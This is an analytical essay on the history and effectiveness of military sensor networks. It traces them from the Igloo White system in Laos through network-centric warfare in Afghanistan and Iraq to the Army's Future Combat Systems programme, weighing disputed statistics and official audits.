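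Analysts then passed the target to the air controllers who directed the strikes. Aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes. GAO says a spotter aircraft normally went to look for the target first, but its crew often saw nothing at night or in bad weather. Brigadier General William Evans, who oversaw the Air Force's use of sensors, explained in 1971 that the sensors could not locate each truck precisely. Aircraft therefore used wide-area weapons against the zone where the trucks were thought to be.

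People interpreted the signals, chose the targets and dropped the bombs, so a human was in the loop throughout, as with SAGE. But for many strikes they knew the target only as a pattern of signals and a predicted position. If the analysts misread the pattern, the bomber crew had little chance of noticing.

Predicted positions also depended on knowing where the sensors were. The Air Force came to rely on fast jets to drop them, with runs at 550 knots about 500 feet above the ground, according to HistoryNet. Even with radio navigation, a jet at that speed couldn't drop every sensor at its mapped position. In 1972 technicians modified some sensors to locate anti-aircraft missile sites by the hum of their diesel generators. The method was accurate to within 12 yards in tests in Florida, but in Laos aircraft responding to the sound of a generator bombed one of the sensors instead.

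Batteries were a constant expense because they ran down after a few weeks, and aircraft then had to fly back over anti-aircraft guns to drop replacement sensors. Engineers did reduce this expense. GAO found that the cost of a common air-dropped seismic sensor fell from $32.20 per day of useful life in 1968 to $16.10 in 1970.

### How the North Vietnamese responded

North Vietnamese crews destroyed some sensors and moved others to places where they would pick up nothing useful. They drove animals along the trail to set off the seismic sensors, and hung buckets of urine in trees to confuse a chemical sensor designed to detect people by their scent. The North Vietnamese probably gained more from hiding the roads, shooting at the aircraft and learning the Air Force's habits than from these tricks, though the tricks are best remembered.

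The North Vietnamese built trellises over the roads and covered them with vines, branches and potted plants. By January 1973, according to Nalty, trucks could drive the whole length of the trail under cover except at river crossings. Anti-aircraft gunners shot down more than 150 aircraft in four dry seasons and forced others to search from so high up that their own sensors worked poorly. In the 1971–72 season, surface-to-air missiles drove the AC-130 gunships, the Air Force's best aircraft for attacking trucks, away from busy parts of the trail.

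Drivers also exploited a gap in the Air Force's timetable. Daytime fighter-bombers tended to return to base in the late afternoon, when their ground crews changed shifts, and the gunships waited for darkness. In 1971–72 the North Vietnamese ran convoys in the hours between, at little risk. Better sensors could have reported those convoys, but few aircraft would have been overhead to attack them.

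### Counting trucks

Most traffic moved in the dry season, roughly November to April, so the Air Force tallied its results by dry season. Its headquarters in Saigon, the Seventh Air Force, reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. Analysts later tightened the counting rules and cut the last figure by 1,500. Nalty gives a total of 46,000 for four dry seasons.

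Few people outside the Seventh Air Force accepted these numbers. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that most American officials, including Air Force officers, discounted them by about 30 per cent. The staff added that the latest claim far exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed North Vietnam owned. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that cut pilots' claims by 75 per cent.

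The choice of discount matters a lot. HistoryNet cites intelligence estimates that North Vietnam had 2,500 to 3,000 trucks in Laos in the 1970–71 dry season, of which 500 to 1,000 moved on a given night. The table compares the claim with a fleet of 3,000 and is based on the assumption that 750 trucks moved on each of 180 nights, or 135,000 truck-nights.

| Discount | Trucks destroyed or damaged | Compared with the fleet in Laos | Chance of a hit per truck per night |
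|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 6.7 times | 15% |
| 30% | 14,000 | 4.7 times | 10% |
| 75% | 5,000 | 1.7 times | 4% |

At the full figure, only about one truck in five would get through ten nights on the road unharmed. With the 30 per cent discount, it would be one in three. Either result would mean that Igloo White and the aircraft were inflicting catastrophic losses on the North Vietnamese, who were importing fewer than 6,000 trucks a year in 1968–70. A 75 per cent discount brings the figure down to 5,000, and about two trucks in three would then get through ten nights. Those losses would be painful but bearable, because roughly one year's imports would replace them.

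The traffic on the trail suggests that the lower figure is closer to the truth. Historian Earl Tilford, who once briefed the Seventh Air Force's generals, told them one morning that aircraft had destroyed or damaged more than 300 trucks overnight. One general said North Vietnam was finished as a military force, but traffic was just as heavy the following night.

The higher claims can reasonably be defended. Air Force historian Eduard Mark found "a rough correspondence" between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He thought this made the claims a reasonable basis for discussion, though it did not prove them. The CIA's estimates also had errors, and its 75 per cent discount was arbitrary. The headline figures included damaged trucks, which could be repaired and hit again, so the total could exceed the size of the fleet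 even if everyone reported honestly.

Mark's comparison is weaker for 1970–71, when the claim was more than three times a recent year's imports. It also holds only if North Vietnam bought trucks to replace losses. Truck orders rose sharply in 1971, but North Vietnam's other imports nearly tripled, and Nalty thinks the country was more likely preparing for its 1972 invasion than replacing losses. The number of trucks permanently lost in 1970–71 was probably much closer to 5,000 than to 20,000, though the surviving counts can't settle it.

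### How much of this was Igloo White's work?

All these figures cover the whole air campaign against the trail, and the published claims do not show how many trucks the aircraft found because of the sensors. The AC-130s, the most effective weapon against trucks, used information from Task Force Alpha but mostly found targets with their own night-vision and heat-detecting equipment and a device that could pick up truck engines from ten miles away.

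Crews separately reported the results of Commando Bolt strikes, the ones that depended most directly on the sensors. Project CHECO (2020), a declassified Air Force report from the war, records 2,586 of these strikes on moving targets from October 1970 to April 1971. Crews reported destroying 338 trucks, about one for every eight strikes and less than 2 per cent of the trucks claimed for the dry season.

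Air Force analysts considered the crews' count conservative. Crews also reported 1,460 secondary explosions and fires, some of which must have been burning trucks or fuel. Weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 per cent of the strikes on trucks, but if those strikes did as well as the others, the count would rise only to about 560. Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Seventh Air Force, doubted that anyone could prove that Commando Bolt had "killed a single truck".

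The sensors still showed which roads were busy and when, and they helped analysts find truck parks and storage areas. The Commando Bolt figures don't include these uses, which may have been the more valuable part of the system. But Evans and others told the public that sensors guided aircraft straight to moving convoys, and such strikes accounted for a very small share of the claimed destruction.

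### Did enough supplies get through?

Trucks mattered only because of their cargo, and estimates of how much of it arrived vary widely. The Seventh Air Force estimated that North Vietnam sent about 60,000 tons down the trail in the 1970–71 dry season and that at least 10,000 tons, about a sixth, reached its troops in South Vietnam. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, estimated that more than two thirds arrived over the course of the war. Major General George Keegan, who had been the Seventh Air Force's head of intelligence, thought air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's logistics.

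Even the amount of supplies that the Air Force estimated got through may have been enough for North Vietnam. Ten thousand tons over a six-month season is about 55 tons a day, more than five times the minimum that the scientists had considered possible in 1966, although the war had changed since then and the North Vietnamese were using heavier weapons. They could also fight less when supplies ran low. Thayer concluded that the bombing probably limited the scale of the fighting in the South, but that the limit was high.

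Results were even worse in the rainy season. The CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970) concluded that the summer's operations had destroyed few supplies, and that this was to be expected.

Colonel Herman Gilster, an Air Force analyst, made the best case that the campaign worked. He argued that the volume of supplies getting through fell sharply in the campaign's last two dry seasons, and that North Vietnam may have invaded in March 1972 because its stocks in the South would soon have been too small to fight with. That is possible, but an army short of supplies does not usually launch its largest offensive of the war. Nalty concludes that the campaign only inconvenienced the enemy.

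In 1966, McNamara described to the President a barrier "choking off" the new infiltration routes. After 1968, the campaign aimed only to make using the trail expensive, which some defenders say was all the Air Force ever intended. The result was disappointing by either standard, because North Vietnam absorbed the losses and kept using the trail. Much of the material cost fell on the Soviet Union, China and the other allies that supplied the trucks.

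### The 1971 audit

Senator William Proxmire, a critic of Pentagon spending, asked GAO in August 1970 to find out what the sensors had cost and whether they worked. GAO put the cost at $1.4 billion for fiscal years 1967 to 1970. Congress had approved another $219.7 million for 1971.

GAO concluded that an objective evaluation of the sensors' effectiveness was "not feasible". The auditors thought that the sensors had probably saved some American lives, destroyed some enemy vehicles and supplies, and allowed commanders to use fewer troops in combat, but they could not quantify any of these effects. Someone had to inspect a target almost immediately to know what a strike had achieved, and often the weather was bad, no troops were available, or the area was too dangerous. The scientists had foreseen this problem and recommended counting trucks before and after the barrier was installed. GAO left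 it to Congress and the administration to decide, as a matter of policy, whether to buy more sensors.

The auditors also found no indication that sensors would reduce the military's overall need for people. The sensors freed some troops from guard duty and routine surveillance, but the system needed analysts, technicians, relay crews and pilots to drop replacement sensors. In 1970 the Air Force switched to a small relay aircraft that could fly without a crew, which might have saved some of that labour, but a pilot flew it on every operational mission.

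Other sources give different costs, mostly because they cover different things. Proxmire told the Senate in March 1971 that the electronic battlefield cost $3.25 billion. GAO explained that its figure left out the Army's new computer systems for directing artillery and other forces, as well as night-vision equipment and similar devices. The figure included sensors used inside South Vietnam and the special mines and bombs that went with them, but not the pay of the people who operated the system. Nalty gives $1.68 billion for surveillance equipment such as sensors and computers, $450 million for laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications, and about $200 million a year for operations. Most of the scientists' $800 million a year had been for mines and cluster bombs, in quantities the scaled-down system never used.

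None of these figures covers the whole campaign. American fighter-bombers flew 426,000 sorties over the trail in southern Laos, according to HistoryNet, and attacking it cost billions of dollars a year. The sensors and computers accounted for a fairly small part of that cost.

### Khe Sanh and the tanks

The same sensors were much more successful at Khe Sanh, in the north-western corner of South Vietnam. When North Vietnamese forces surrounded the Marine base there in January 1968, aircraft dropped sensors among them and along the routes to the base. Officers combined the signals with aerial photographs and other intelligence, and used them to direct artillery and air strikes. The Marines, who had opposed the McNamara Line, agreed that the sensors tracked the enemy very well. The siege ended in April, and that month the Pentagon approved sensors for ground operations throughout South Vietnam.

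Khe Sanh was an easier problem than the trail in almost every way. The defenders had one place to protect and a limited number of approaches to watch. Nearly anyone moving outside the base was an enemy, so the sensors only had to detect people, not identify them. Artillery inside the base could fire within minutes. The defenders also didn't need to stop every soldier, because knowing where an attack was forming was useful in itself. But nobody measured how much the sensors contributed, and heavy bombing and artillery fire would have hurt the besiegers even without them.

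Sensors did not always work well even on a compact battlefield. In the summer of 1972, Task Force Alpha used more than 700 sensors around Hue and Quang Tri to locate North Vietnamese artillery by sound, at a cost of about $5.2 million. The signals contributed to 204 air strikes, but the task force could not prove that they had led to the destruction of a single gun. Locating a gun precisely enough to hit it was much harder than detecting that the enemy was nearby, which had been so useful at Khe Sanh.

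The worst failure on the trail came in 1972. North Vietnam invaded the South on 30 March with tanks and heavy artillery, and some of the tanks had come all the way down the trail without the sensors detecting them. An Air Force officer had boasted in 1971 that the enemy used to have darkness and trees to hide in, and "now he has nothing". After the invasion, General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Air Force in the Pacific, asked his analysts how they had missed so much.

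That May, C. V. Sturdevant, one of the analysts, answered that the sensors themselves had not failed. The Air Force had wrongly assumed that they covered every route, when they covered only known roads that vehicles could use. The North Vietnamese had been building one or two miles of new road a day even at the height of the bombing, and much of the equipment may have travelled at least part of the way on roads that no American had found. A quiet sensor could mean that traffic had stopped or that it had moved elsewhere. Sturdevant thought that a sensor network could have detected the build-up if reconnaissance had first found most of the roads and the Air Force had planted many more sensors and hired enough people to interpret their signals. He concluded that in southern Laos this would have taken too much money and too many lives.

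## Did networking forces give commanders the awareness that was promised?

Igloo White connected one network of sensors to one control centre. In the 1990s a group of American officers and officials proposed linking almost everything the armed forces owned. Computers and communications had improved enormously, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and American forces had just defeated Iraq quickly in the 1991 Gulf War.

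Admiral William Owens, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described an early version of the idea in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (1996). He divided the new equipment into three groups: sensors, the computers and communications that turn sensor reports into orders, and precise weapons. The Pentagon planned and paid for these separately, but he argued that they were becoming a single system whose parts made one another more powerful.

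Owens promised commanders dominant knowledge of the battlefield, from automatic recognition of targets to the enemy's plans. They would learn what their strikes had done sooner and more accurately than ever before, something the Air Force had never managed in Laos. The approach would help in cities and jungles as well as in open desert, and it might allow a smaller force. He still expected war to be confusing, and thought the side that reduced its own confusion most, relative to its enemy's, would win.

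In January 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, who advised the Joint Staff on technology, popularized the name "network-centric warfare" in the US Naval Institute's journal. One of their aims was "lockout", a position so strong that the enemy has no useful moves left. They took the term from business, where VHS had shut out the competing Betamax video format. In a critical reply, *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Marine colonel T. X. Hammes summarized their argument as a claim that networks would give their owner total dominance and leave enemies no choice but to submit.

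Garstka made a more careful case in a 1999 book with David Alberts and Frederick Stein. The three warned that nobody was yet an expert on the subject. They also wrote that a network could not make up for unsuitable weapons, and that awareness depended on collecting information as well as sharing it.

Supporters of the theory reduced it to a chain of four claims, which RAND later tried to test:

1. Linking forces well lets them share more information.
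2. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone the same awareness of the situation.
3. Shared awareness lets units coordinate with one another without waiting for orders, and lets commanders act faster.
4. Together, these changes greatly increase the force's effectiveness.

The third claim contains the theory's two main terms. "Self-synchronization" means that scattered units organize themselves around a shared picture. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* describes "speed of command" as the conversion of better information into action.

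The second claim is the weakest. Sharing can improve information, because two radars that detect an aircraft from different angles can locate it better than either could alone. It can also spread one unit's knowledge to all the others. But sharing can't produce a report about something nobody has detected.

### Metcalfe's law and the light bulb

Supporters often appealed to Metcalfe's law, the claim that a network's potential value grows roughly with the square of its size, as the number of possible links does. A network of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible two-way links, so 10 units have 45 and 100 units have 4,950.

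The arithmetic correctly counts the possible links but doesn't measure how useful each one is. A link between two tanks that can see each other may add nothing, while a link between one tank and the radar aircraft that has spotted an ambush could save the whole unit. Extra links also add messages that somebody has to read.

In an appendix, Alberts, Garstka and Stein called the usual version of Metcalfe's law a gross oversimplification. They expected that most possible exchanges would never happen, that a few busy clusters would account for most of the value, and that the value of each exchange would depend on its content, quality and timing. With those qualifications, the law gives no reason to expect that doubling the size of a military network will quadruple its usefulness, or even double it.

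Their examples from business were more informative. When a Wal-Mart checkout scanned a light bulb, the manufacturer learned of the sale at once and could make another. Delivery companies knew where all their parcels were. These businesses had excellent awareness because everyone involved cooperated. The goods carried bar codes, and customers had no reason to disguise what they were buying.

### Fighters with a shared picture

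The most convincing numbers for the theory came from fighter aircraft. In the mid-1990s, at Congress's request, the Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows every pilot the same map of nearby aircraft. They flew more than 12,000 training sorties, in fights ranging from two F-15s against two opponents to eight against 16. Both groups of F-15s had help from an AWACS, a radar aircraft that detects other aircraft and directs fighters. The opposing aircraft had only voice radio, and their capability stayed the same throughout.

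The kill ratio is the number of enemy aircraft "shot down" for each F-15 lost.

| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

For every 100 opponents they shot down by day, the F-15s lost about 32 of their own aircraft without the link and 12 with it. That is a very large effect for communications equipment, and it was almost the same at night.

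RAND explained in 2005 that a speaker on the radio could describe about three aircraft positions every ten seconds, and that a position more than ten seconds old was nearly useless in a fast fight. In a battle of four against four with one AWACS, a single voice channel could therefore update at most three of the nine aircraft before the information went stale. Pilots had to listen to two channels, build a mental map from what they heard and keep correcting it. Link 16 could transmit 128 positions a second and displayed the map for them.

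Pilots told RAND that this freed up time and made new tactics possible. A wingman no longer had to guard against attackers from unknown directions and could join the attack. One fighter could also chase an opponent towards friendly fighters that had their radars off. In these tactics, pilots synchronized themselves much as the theory described.

RAND's explanation is less certain than the kill ratios. RAND had no measurements of what the pilots knew or how they made decisions, so it analyzed the opening of one typical fight and formally interviewed two pilots. It acknowledged that the analysis was not fully conclusive. The study's sponsor was also hardly neutral. Cebrowski directed the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which funded the study with another Pentagon office, and Garstka monitored the project. But the kill ratios came from the Air Force's earlier trials, and such a large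 improvement would be hard to explain unless the link caused most of it.

The trials tested how well forces shared information more than how well they detected the enemy. In RAND's example, the AWACS could detect every aircraft in the area, and Link 16 passed that information to the pilots. RAND scored the information from the aircraft's own sensors at 0.28 out of 1 both with and without the link, because the sensors were identical. Radar also detects an aircraft in open sky much more easily than a soldier under a rock.

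### Blue Force Tracker

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was the first large test of networked ground forces. One of its successes was Blue Force Tracker, which showed commanders where their own vehicles were. Each equipped vehicle sent its GPS position and an identifying code by satellite. MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) reports that at least 2,500 vehicles were tracked. That was roughly a quarter of the about 10,000 vehicles that crossed the border from Kuwait, enough to show where the main units were.

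Commanders in Qatar watched the positions on a large plasma screen. The system could also carry short text messages, which headquarters sometimes used to give basic orders to units that had driven beyond the range of their radios. Owen Cote, a security researcher at MIT, said the military had meant the system only as an extra, but it became "the primary method of control".

These facts show that the equipment worked and that commanders relied on it, but not how many accidental attacks on friendly troops it prevented or how much it sped up the advance. Still, knowing where one's own forces are is a major part of battlefield awareness, and SAGE and Igloo White had done little to give ground armies that knowledge.

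### An enemy who avoided the radio

The military had received a warning in July and August 2002, when Joint Forces Command, the headquarters responsible for trying out new ways of fighting, ran a war game called Millennium Challenge. The game cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live exercises by thousands of troops. The American side, Blue, had the networks and sensors that planners expected to have later in the decade. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general and a critic of network-centric warfare, commanded the enemy side, Red, in a fictional Persian Gulf state.

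Van Riper expected Blue to listen to his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier and used light signals to launch aircraft. When a Blue fleet approached, he attacked first with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded 16 American ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier.

The organizers put the ships back in play and continued the exercise. They then restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper gave up command of his side in protest. The official report later acknowledged that these restrictions had grown until the ending was scripted.

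Restarting the game was reasonable, because it would otherwise have ended in its first days, before thousands of troops could practise the later stages. Scripting the ending was harder to defend, since a Blue victory could no longer count as evidence that Blue's methods worked. The ship losses aren't a reliable forecast either, because they depended on how the computer modelled missiles, boats and ships' defences. But the couriers were a realistic countermeasure. Any enemy with motorcycles could have used them, and a network built to intercept radio signals could not have intercepted their messages.

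### Hidden positions in the Shah-i-Kot valley

Al Qaeda had already used similar methods against real American forces. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American special forces in Afghanistan directed air strikes in support of local militias. At first the Taliban were easy to spot. *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle, 2002) describes fighters standing on ridge crests and coming out to inspect bomb craters while American observers were still watching. At Bishqab on 21 October, American troops spotted them from 8 to 10 kilometres away.

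The enemy adapted within weeks. By 5 November, al Qaeda fighters at Bai Beche were hidden so well that observers could see a trench system but not locate many of the men in it. In December, south of Kandahar, al Qaeda fighters in culverts and wrecked vehicles went unnoticed until they opened fire. Others crept along dry stream beds to within 100 to 200 metres of American and allied troops. Biddle notes that Marine officers who had played the enemy in a prewar exercise had suggested much the same approach.

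Before sending troops into the Shah-i-Kot valley in eastern Afghanistan for Operation Anaconda in March 2002, American commanders concentrated every available surveillance system on an area of about ten kilometres by ten. Biddle found that these systems had detected fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions that American forces eventually identified. Most of the fire that hit the troops came from positions they did not know about.

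His evidence is good but not precise. He interviewed 46 participants and analysts, read military records and visited the battlefield. The figure rests largely on the recollections of officers who fought there, and it counts positions rather than fighters. If anything, it probably overstates how well the sensors performed, because it omits positions that nobody ever found.

Estimates of the enemy's numbers were even further off. The operation's order put 125 to 200 fighters in the valley, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Echoes of Anaconda*. Planners had expected to outnumber the enemy seven to one, but the two sides were about equal in number. *Anaconda*, a critical study of the planning, puts the enemy at five to ten times the expected strength. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the operation, said a year later that about half the intelligence had probably been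 right.

American forces still took the valley, and Kugler's *Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan* records a favourable verdict from General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war. The troops succeeded partly in the old way, by advancing until the defenders fired and revealed their positions. Biddle argues that this remains the only sure way to find a skilled enemy who is hiding.

He explains how al Qaeda defeated such advanced equipment. Fighters sheltered under overhanging rock, which hid them from above. They wore herdsmen's robes and walked in small groups, so they looked like herdsmen. They used runners and telephone wires instead of radios, which left little to intercept.

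Afghanistan's mountains offer unusually good cover, but most countries have enough for soldiers to hide. Biddle calculates that woods or towns occupy more than a quarter of Somalia and 46 per cent of the Philippines. Cover also tends to lie in scattered patches. On one Second World War battlefield in Normandy, it occupies only 26 per cent of the land, but more than 80 per cent of the one-kilometre squares contain some, so a soldier there seldom has far to walk to reach it.

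### Three brigades at Objective Peach

Iraq's army hid much less well, yet an American battalion still did not learn that a large part of it was coming. On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion captured a bridge over the Euphrates, code-named Objective Peach, about 30 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. He had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley armoured vehicles, and nobody had been able to tell him what was defending the bridge.

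That night he received one warning. An intercepted message indicated that a single Iraqi brigade was moving south from the airport. At 3 a.m. three brigades attacked from three directions, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured personnel carriers and between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers. "We got nothing until they slammed into us," Marcone told MIT Technology Review. His battalion won decisively, thanks to better training and equipment, air support and Iraqi incompetence.

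Marcone had Blue Force Tracker in his own tank, so he could see where friendly units were that night, but he knew almost nothing about the enemy. If all 44 of his tanks and Bradleys had been able to exchange data with one another, they would have had 946 links, but those links would have revealed the Iraqi brigades only if one of the crews had already seen them.

It is not clear whether American sensors missed the brigades or the warning never reached Marcone. He acknowledged that someone above him might have known. He thought the Iraqis had done nothing special to conceal themselves, and airborne radar is best at detecting masses of moving armour. A week earlier, in a sandstorm, an American radar aircraft had found a Republican Guard unit on the move, and bombers had attacked it. It therefore seems at least as likely that the warning failed to reach him as that the sensors missed the brigades.

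Units at the front had trouble receiving intelligence. The main system for sending them images used microwave relays that had to stand still and within sight of one another, but the army was advancing rapidly towards Baghdad. One brigade's intelligence officer said that when they stopped, raised an antenna and tried to download reports, the computers locked up for 10 to 12 hours. In three cases, Iraqis attacked vehicles that had stopped to receive intelligence about Iraqi forces. The First Marine Division got no new aerial photographs during the war, and reported that it found the enemy by running into them.

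Commanders at headquarters in Qatar and Kuwait, by contrast, had 42 times as much bandwidth as their predecessors in 1991, and at times they stopped accepting data from some sensors because they couldn't process it all. Walter Perry, a RAND researcher who studied the campaign, called the difference between headquarters and the front line a "digital divide". Divisions and higher headquarters had an adequate view of the battlefield, but front-line commanders universally complained that theirs was terrible.

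A warning about the enemy has to pass through several steps, as a bomber's track did in SAGE. Suppose sensors detect 80 per cent of enemy units, analysts correctly recognize 80 per cent of those, and half of the resulting warnings reach the front in time. Headquarters would know of 64 out of every 100 enemy units, and the soldiers about to meet them would know of 32. More sensors would do little for those soldiers until more of the warnings reached them in time.

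### Why friends were easier to find than enemies

Blue Force Tracker solved a much easier problem than finding an enemy. A friendly vehicle reports its own position and identity, so no sensor has to detect or identify it. The report is only a few numbers, so it can travel over a satellite link too slow for photographs. An army also knows how many transmitters it has installed, so somebody can notice when one stops reporting and ask why.

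None of this holds for enemy units, which carry no transmitter that Americans can rely on and will stay silent if they know Americans are listening. Finding them usually takes images or radar data, which need far more bandwidth and someone to interpret them. Nobody knows how many enemy units to expect, so an empty part of the map may be safe or may be unobserved. In Laos in 1972, analysts wrongly took quiet sensors to mean that the enemy was absent.

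A shared map can make it more dangerous to assume that a blank area contains no enemy forces. Every commander sees the same blank area, and each may take the others' confidence as confirmation, even though they all depend on the same sensors. Sharing information improves awareness most when units have seen different things.

The fighter trials fell between these extremes. The opposing pilots did not want to be found, but they were flying in open sky, where an AWACS radar aircraft could detect them. Once it had, the remaining problem was to tell the F-15 pilots quickly, and a data link was very good at that. At Anaconda, by contrast, most of the missing information had never entered the network.

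### The defenders' case

Supporters of networking could point to how fast Iraq fell. Within about three weeks, a much smaller American force than the one used in 1991 had entered Baghdad, some 500 kilometres from the Kuwaiti border. The journalist Noah Shachtman, quoted in Isegoria's *How Technology Almost Lost the War* (2008), wrote that the approach "had worked pretty much as advertised" against the governments of Iraq and Afghanistan. The Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* (2005) called recent progress in both countries most encouraging but added that a great deal of work remained.

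The units did move fast, but awareness of the enemy can't have been the main reason if those in front had so little of it. Blue Force Tracker probably helped, because commanders can let their units move faster when they know where the units are. Iraq's weakness mattered more. Its air force did not attack, many of its soldiers took off their uniforms and walked home, and those who fought had inferior weapons. Even the Lexington Institute's *The Challenge and Promise of Network-Centric Warfare*, which concluded that the approach worked, noted that the opposing forces were markedly inferior.

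The air war supports the theory better. Cebrowski said that more than half of the sorties in Iraq took off without a target and that the crews received one in flight. In earlier wars, hours passed between identifying a target and attacking it. Assigning targets in flight shortened this kill chain considerably, as the theory had predicted, but Cebrowski's figure doesn't show how many of the targets were correct or what the strikes achieved.

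Others blamed the organization. John Arquilla, a specialist in unconventional warfare at the Naval Postgraduate School, argued that the Army had pushed large amounts of new information through an old hierarchy, up to headquarters and back down. He preferred the special forces' methods in Afghanistan, where small teams shared information directly through a web page that one of their members ran in the field.

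He described a night in late 2001 when a pilot noticed flashing lights in the mountains. The pilot radioed the page's manager, who alerted the teams. A nearby team identified a convoy of Taliban trucks, and a Navy aircraft bombed it within minutes.

Direct sharing of this kind could have helped Marcone if anyone in the network had seen the three brigades. The convoy story, though, is a single success told by an advocate. The network got people to the trucks quickly, but the decisive step was still that they went and looked.

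A retired Navy communications officer objected more narrowly in MIT Technology Review's *Letters* (2005) that particular systems, rather than technology as such, had failed in Iraq. The objection is fair for the microwave relays, since Blue Force Tracker's satellite link kept working in the same desert. Engineers could give moving units more satellite capacity, which might make the next war go better. The objection is weaker for Anaconda, where faster communications would have delivered the same incomplete information.

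Years earlier, Owens had written that an army needs only to be less confused than its enemy, which is probably the best defence of network-centric warfare. By that standard, it did well in the conventional battles of 2003. American commanders knew where their own forces were and could strike large enemy formations in a sandstorm, and it is very unlikely that Iraqi generals had anything comparable. But the advantage depended on the kind of enemy.

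### Insurgency

After Baghdad fell, Iraqi insurgents attacked American troops with roadside bombs and then disappeared among the population. They had no tanks for radar to detect, and because they wore no uniforms, a camera could film them clearly without showing that they were insurgents.

Suppose a city of one million people contains 1,000 insurgents, and a system can tell insurgents from civilians with 99 per cent accuracy, far better than anything available at the time. It would correctly flag 990 insurgents, but it would also flag 1 per cent of the 999,000 civilians, or 9,990 people. Only about one in 11 of the people it flagged would be an insurgent. At Khe Sanh, where nearly everyone moving outside the base was an enemy, almost everyone the same system flagged would have been an enemy.

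Networks still helped with particular tasks. Arquilla listed tracking suspicious vehicles, flying small drones over cities, locating snipers by sound and jamming the radio signals that set off bombs. But this help fell far short of revealing the enemy's plans. Loren Thompson of the Lexington Institute, a think tank that had generally supported networking forces, said the networks lacked the sensitivity to keep up with unconventional enemies, because all a network does is "move information around".

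The advantage Owens had counted on could also reverse. American soldiers wore uniforms, drove recognizable vehicles and used a limited number of roads, so insurgents could find them by looking out of a window. The insurgents often knew more about the Americans than the Americans knew about them, despite having far fewer sensors.

The most useful information about insurgents usually came from their neighbours, and soldiers had to patrol the same streets for months to collect it. Network-centric warfare had encouraged the Pentagon to want fewer soldiers and less heavy armour, in the hope that information could replace them. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme was the most ambitious example. Shachtman argued that a small networked force had too few people to secure Iraq and Afghanistan after the invasions. The Lexington Institute's *Technology Lessons from Iraq* asked whether the Pentagon's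 reforms had made defeat more likely.

The size of the occupation force was a political decision, so a theory about networks does not deserve all the blame for it. Iraq might have collapsed into violence even with twice as many American troops. But Owens had claimed in 1996 that the system of systems would work in every kind of conflict, citing Mogadishu as one example, so Iraq's cities were a fair test of that claim.

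## What went wrong with attempts to build one network for a whole force?

The forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 had added networks to vehicles designed decades earlier. The Army tried to design a whole brigade around a network from the start in Future Combat Systems, a program that ran from May 2003 to 2009. The brigade would have 14 new kinds of equipment, including armoured vehicles, drones, ground robots and sensors. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned, calls the program the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned.

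The Army wanted these brigades to reach a distant crisis within days, so it required vehicles that weighed less than 20 tons and fitted inside a C-130, a medium-sized transport aircraft. An Abrams tank weighs more than 60 tons, and a vehicle a third as heavy cannot carry armour that stops the same weapons, so the Army planned to protect the crews with information. They would "see first, understand first, act first", finding enemies through the network and hitting them before they could fire. If an enemy did fire, a defensive system on the vehicle would try to destroy the incoming round, with the armour as the last protection.

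This made the network part of the vehicle's protection. A Future Combat Systems vehicle cut off from the network would have lost much of what was supposed to keep its crew alive, whereas a tank with a broken radio still has its armour.

The Army had reason to doubt the plan before the programme began. During Operation Anaconda in 2002, American sensors had found fewer than half of the enemy positions in a small valley. RAND concluded that the two most important capabilities, transport by C-130 and real-time intelligence about nearby enemies, had the weakest technical basis. The Army had explored its ideas in war games meant to expose problems, then treated the results as proof that the ideas worked. But a war game can't test whether sensors will find the enemy if its designers assume they will.

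### A network for 5,000 radios, tested with 30

The Government Accountability Office (GAO, called the General Accounting Office until 2004), which had audited the Vietnam sensors, reviewed Future Combat Systems every year. Its *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) put the expected cost at $159 billion, which GAO considered too low. The Army had already spent about 60 per cent of its development money, and the most expensive development work was still to come.

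Under its own policy, the Pentagon preferred that a prototype of each critical technology work in realistic conditions before a programme started full development. In 2003 none of the programme's 52 critical technologies met that standard. By January 2009 the Army had cut the list to 44, and three met the standard. The Army rated another 37 one level lower, but independent reviewers had yet to confirm 13 of those ratings.

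The network was further behind. Engineers had tested it with 30 radios, while a brigade might need as many as 5,000. The radios were to relay one another's messages without fixed towers, and GAO noted that such networks perform worse as they grow.

A simple model shows why. Suppose radios are spread evenly over a square area, and each can reach only its neighbours. The number of relays a typical message needs then grows with the square root of the number of radios. Going from 30 radios to 5,000 multiplies the relays by about 13 (√(5,000 ÷ 30) ≈ 12.9). Each radio spends more of its time passing on other people's messages and has about a thirteenth as much capacity left for its own. Real networks can do better if most messages are local or travel by satellite. But Metcalfe's law includes only the links a new member adds, not the airtime that member uses.

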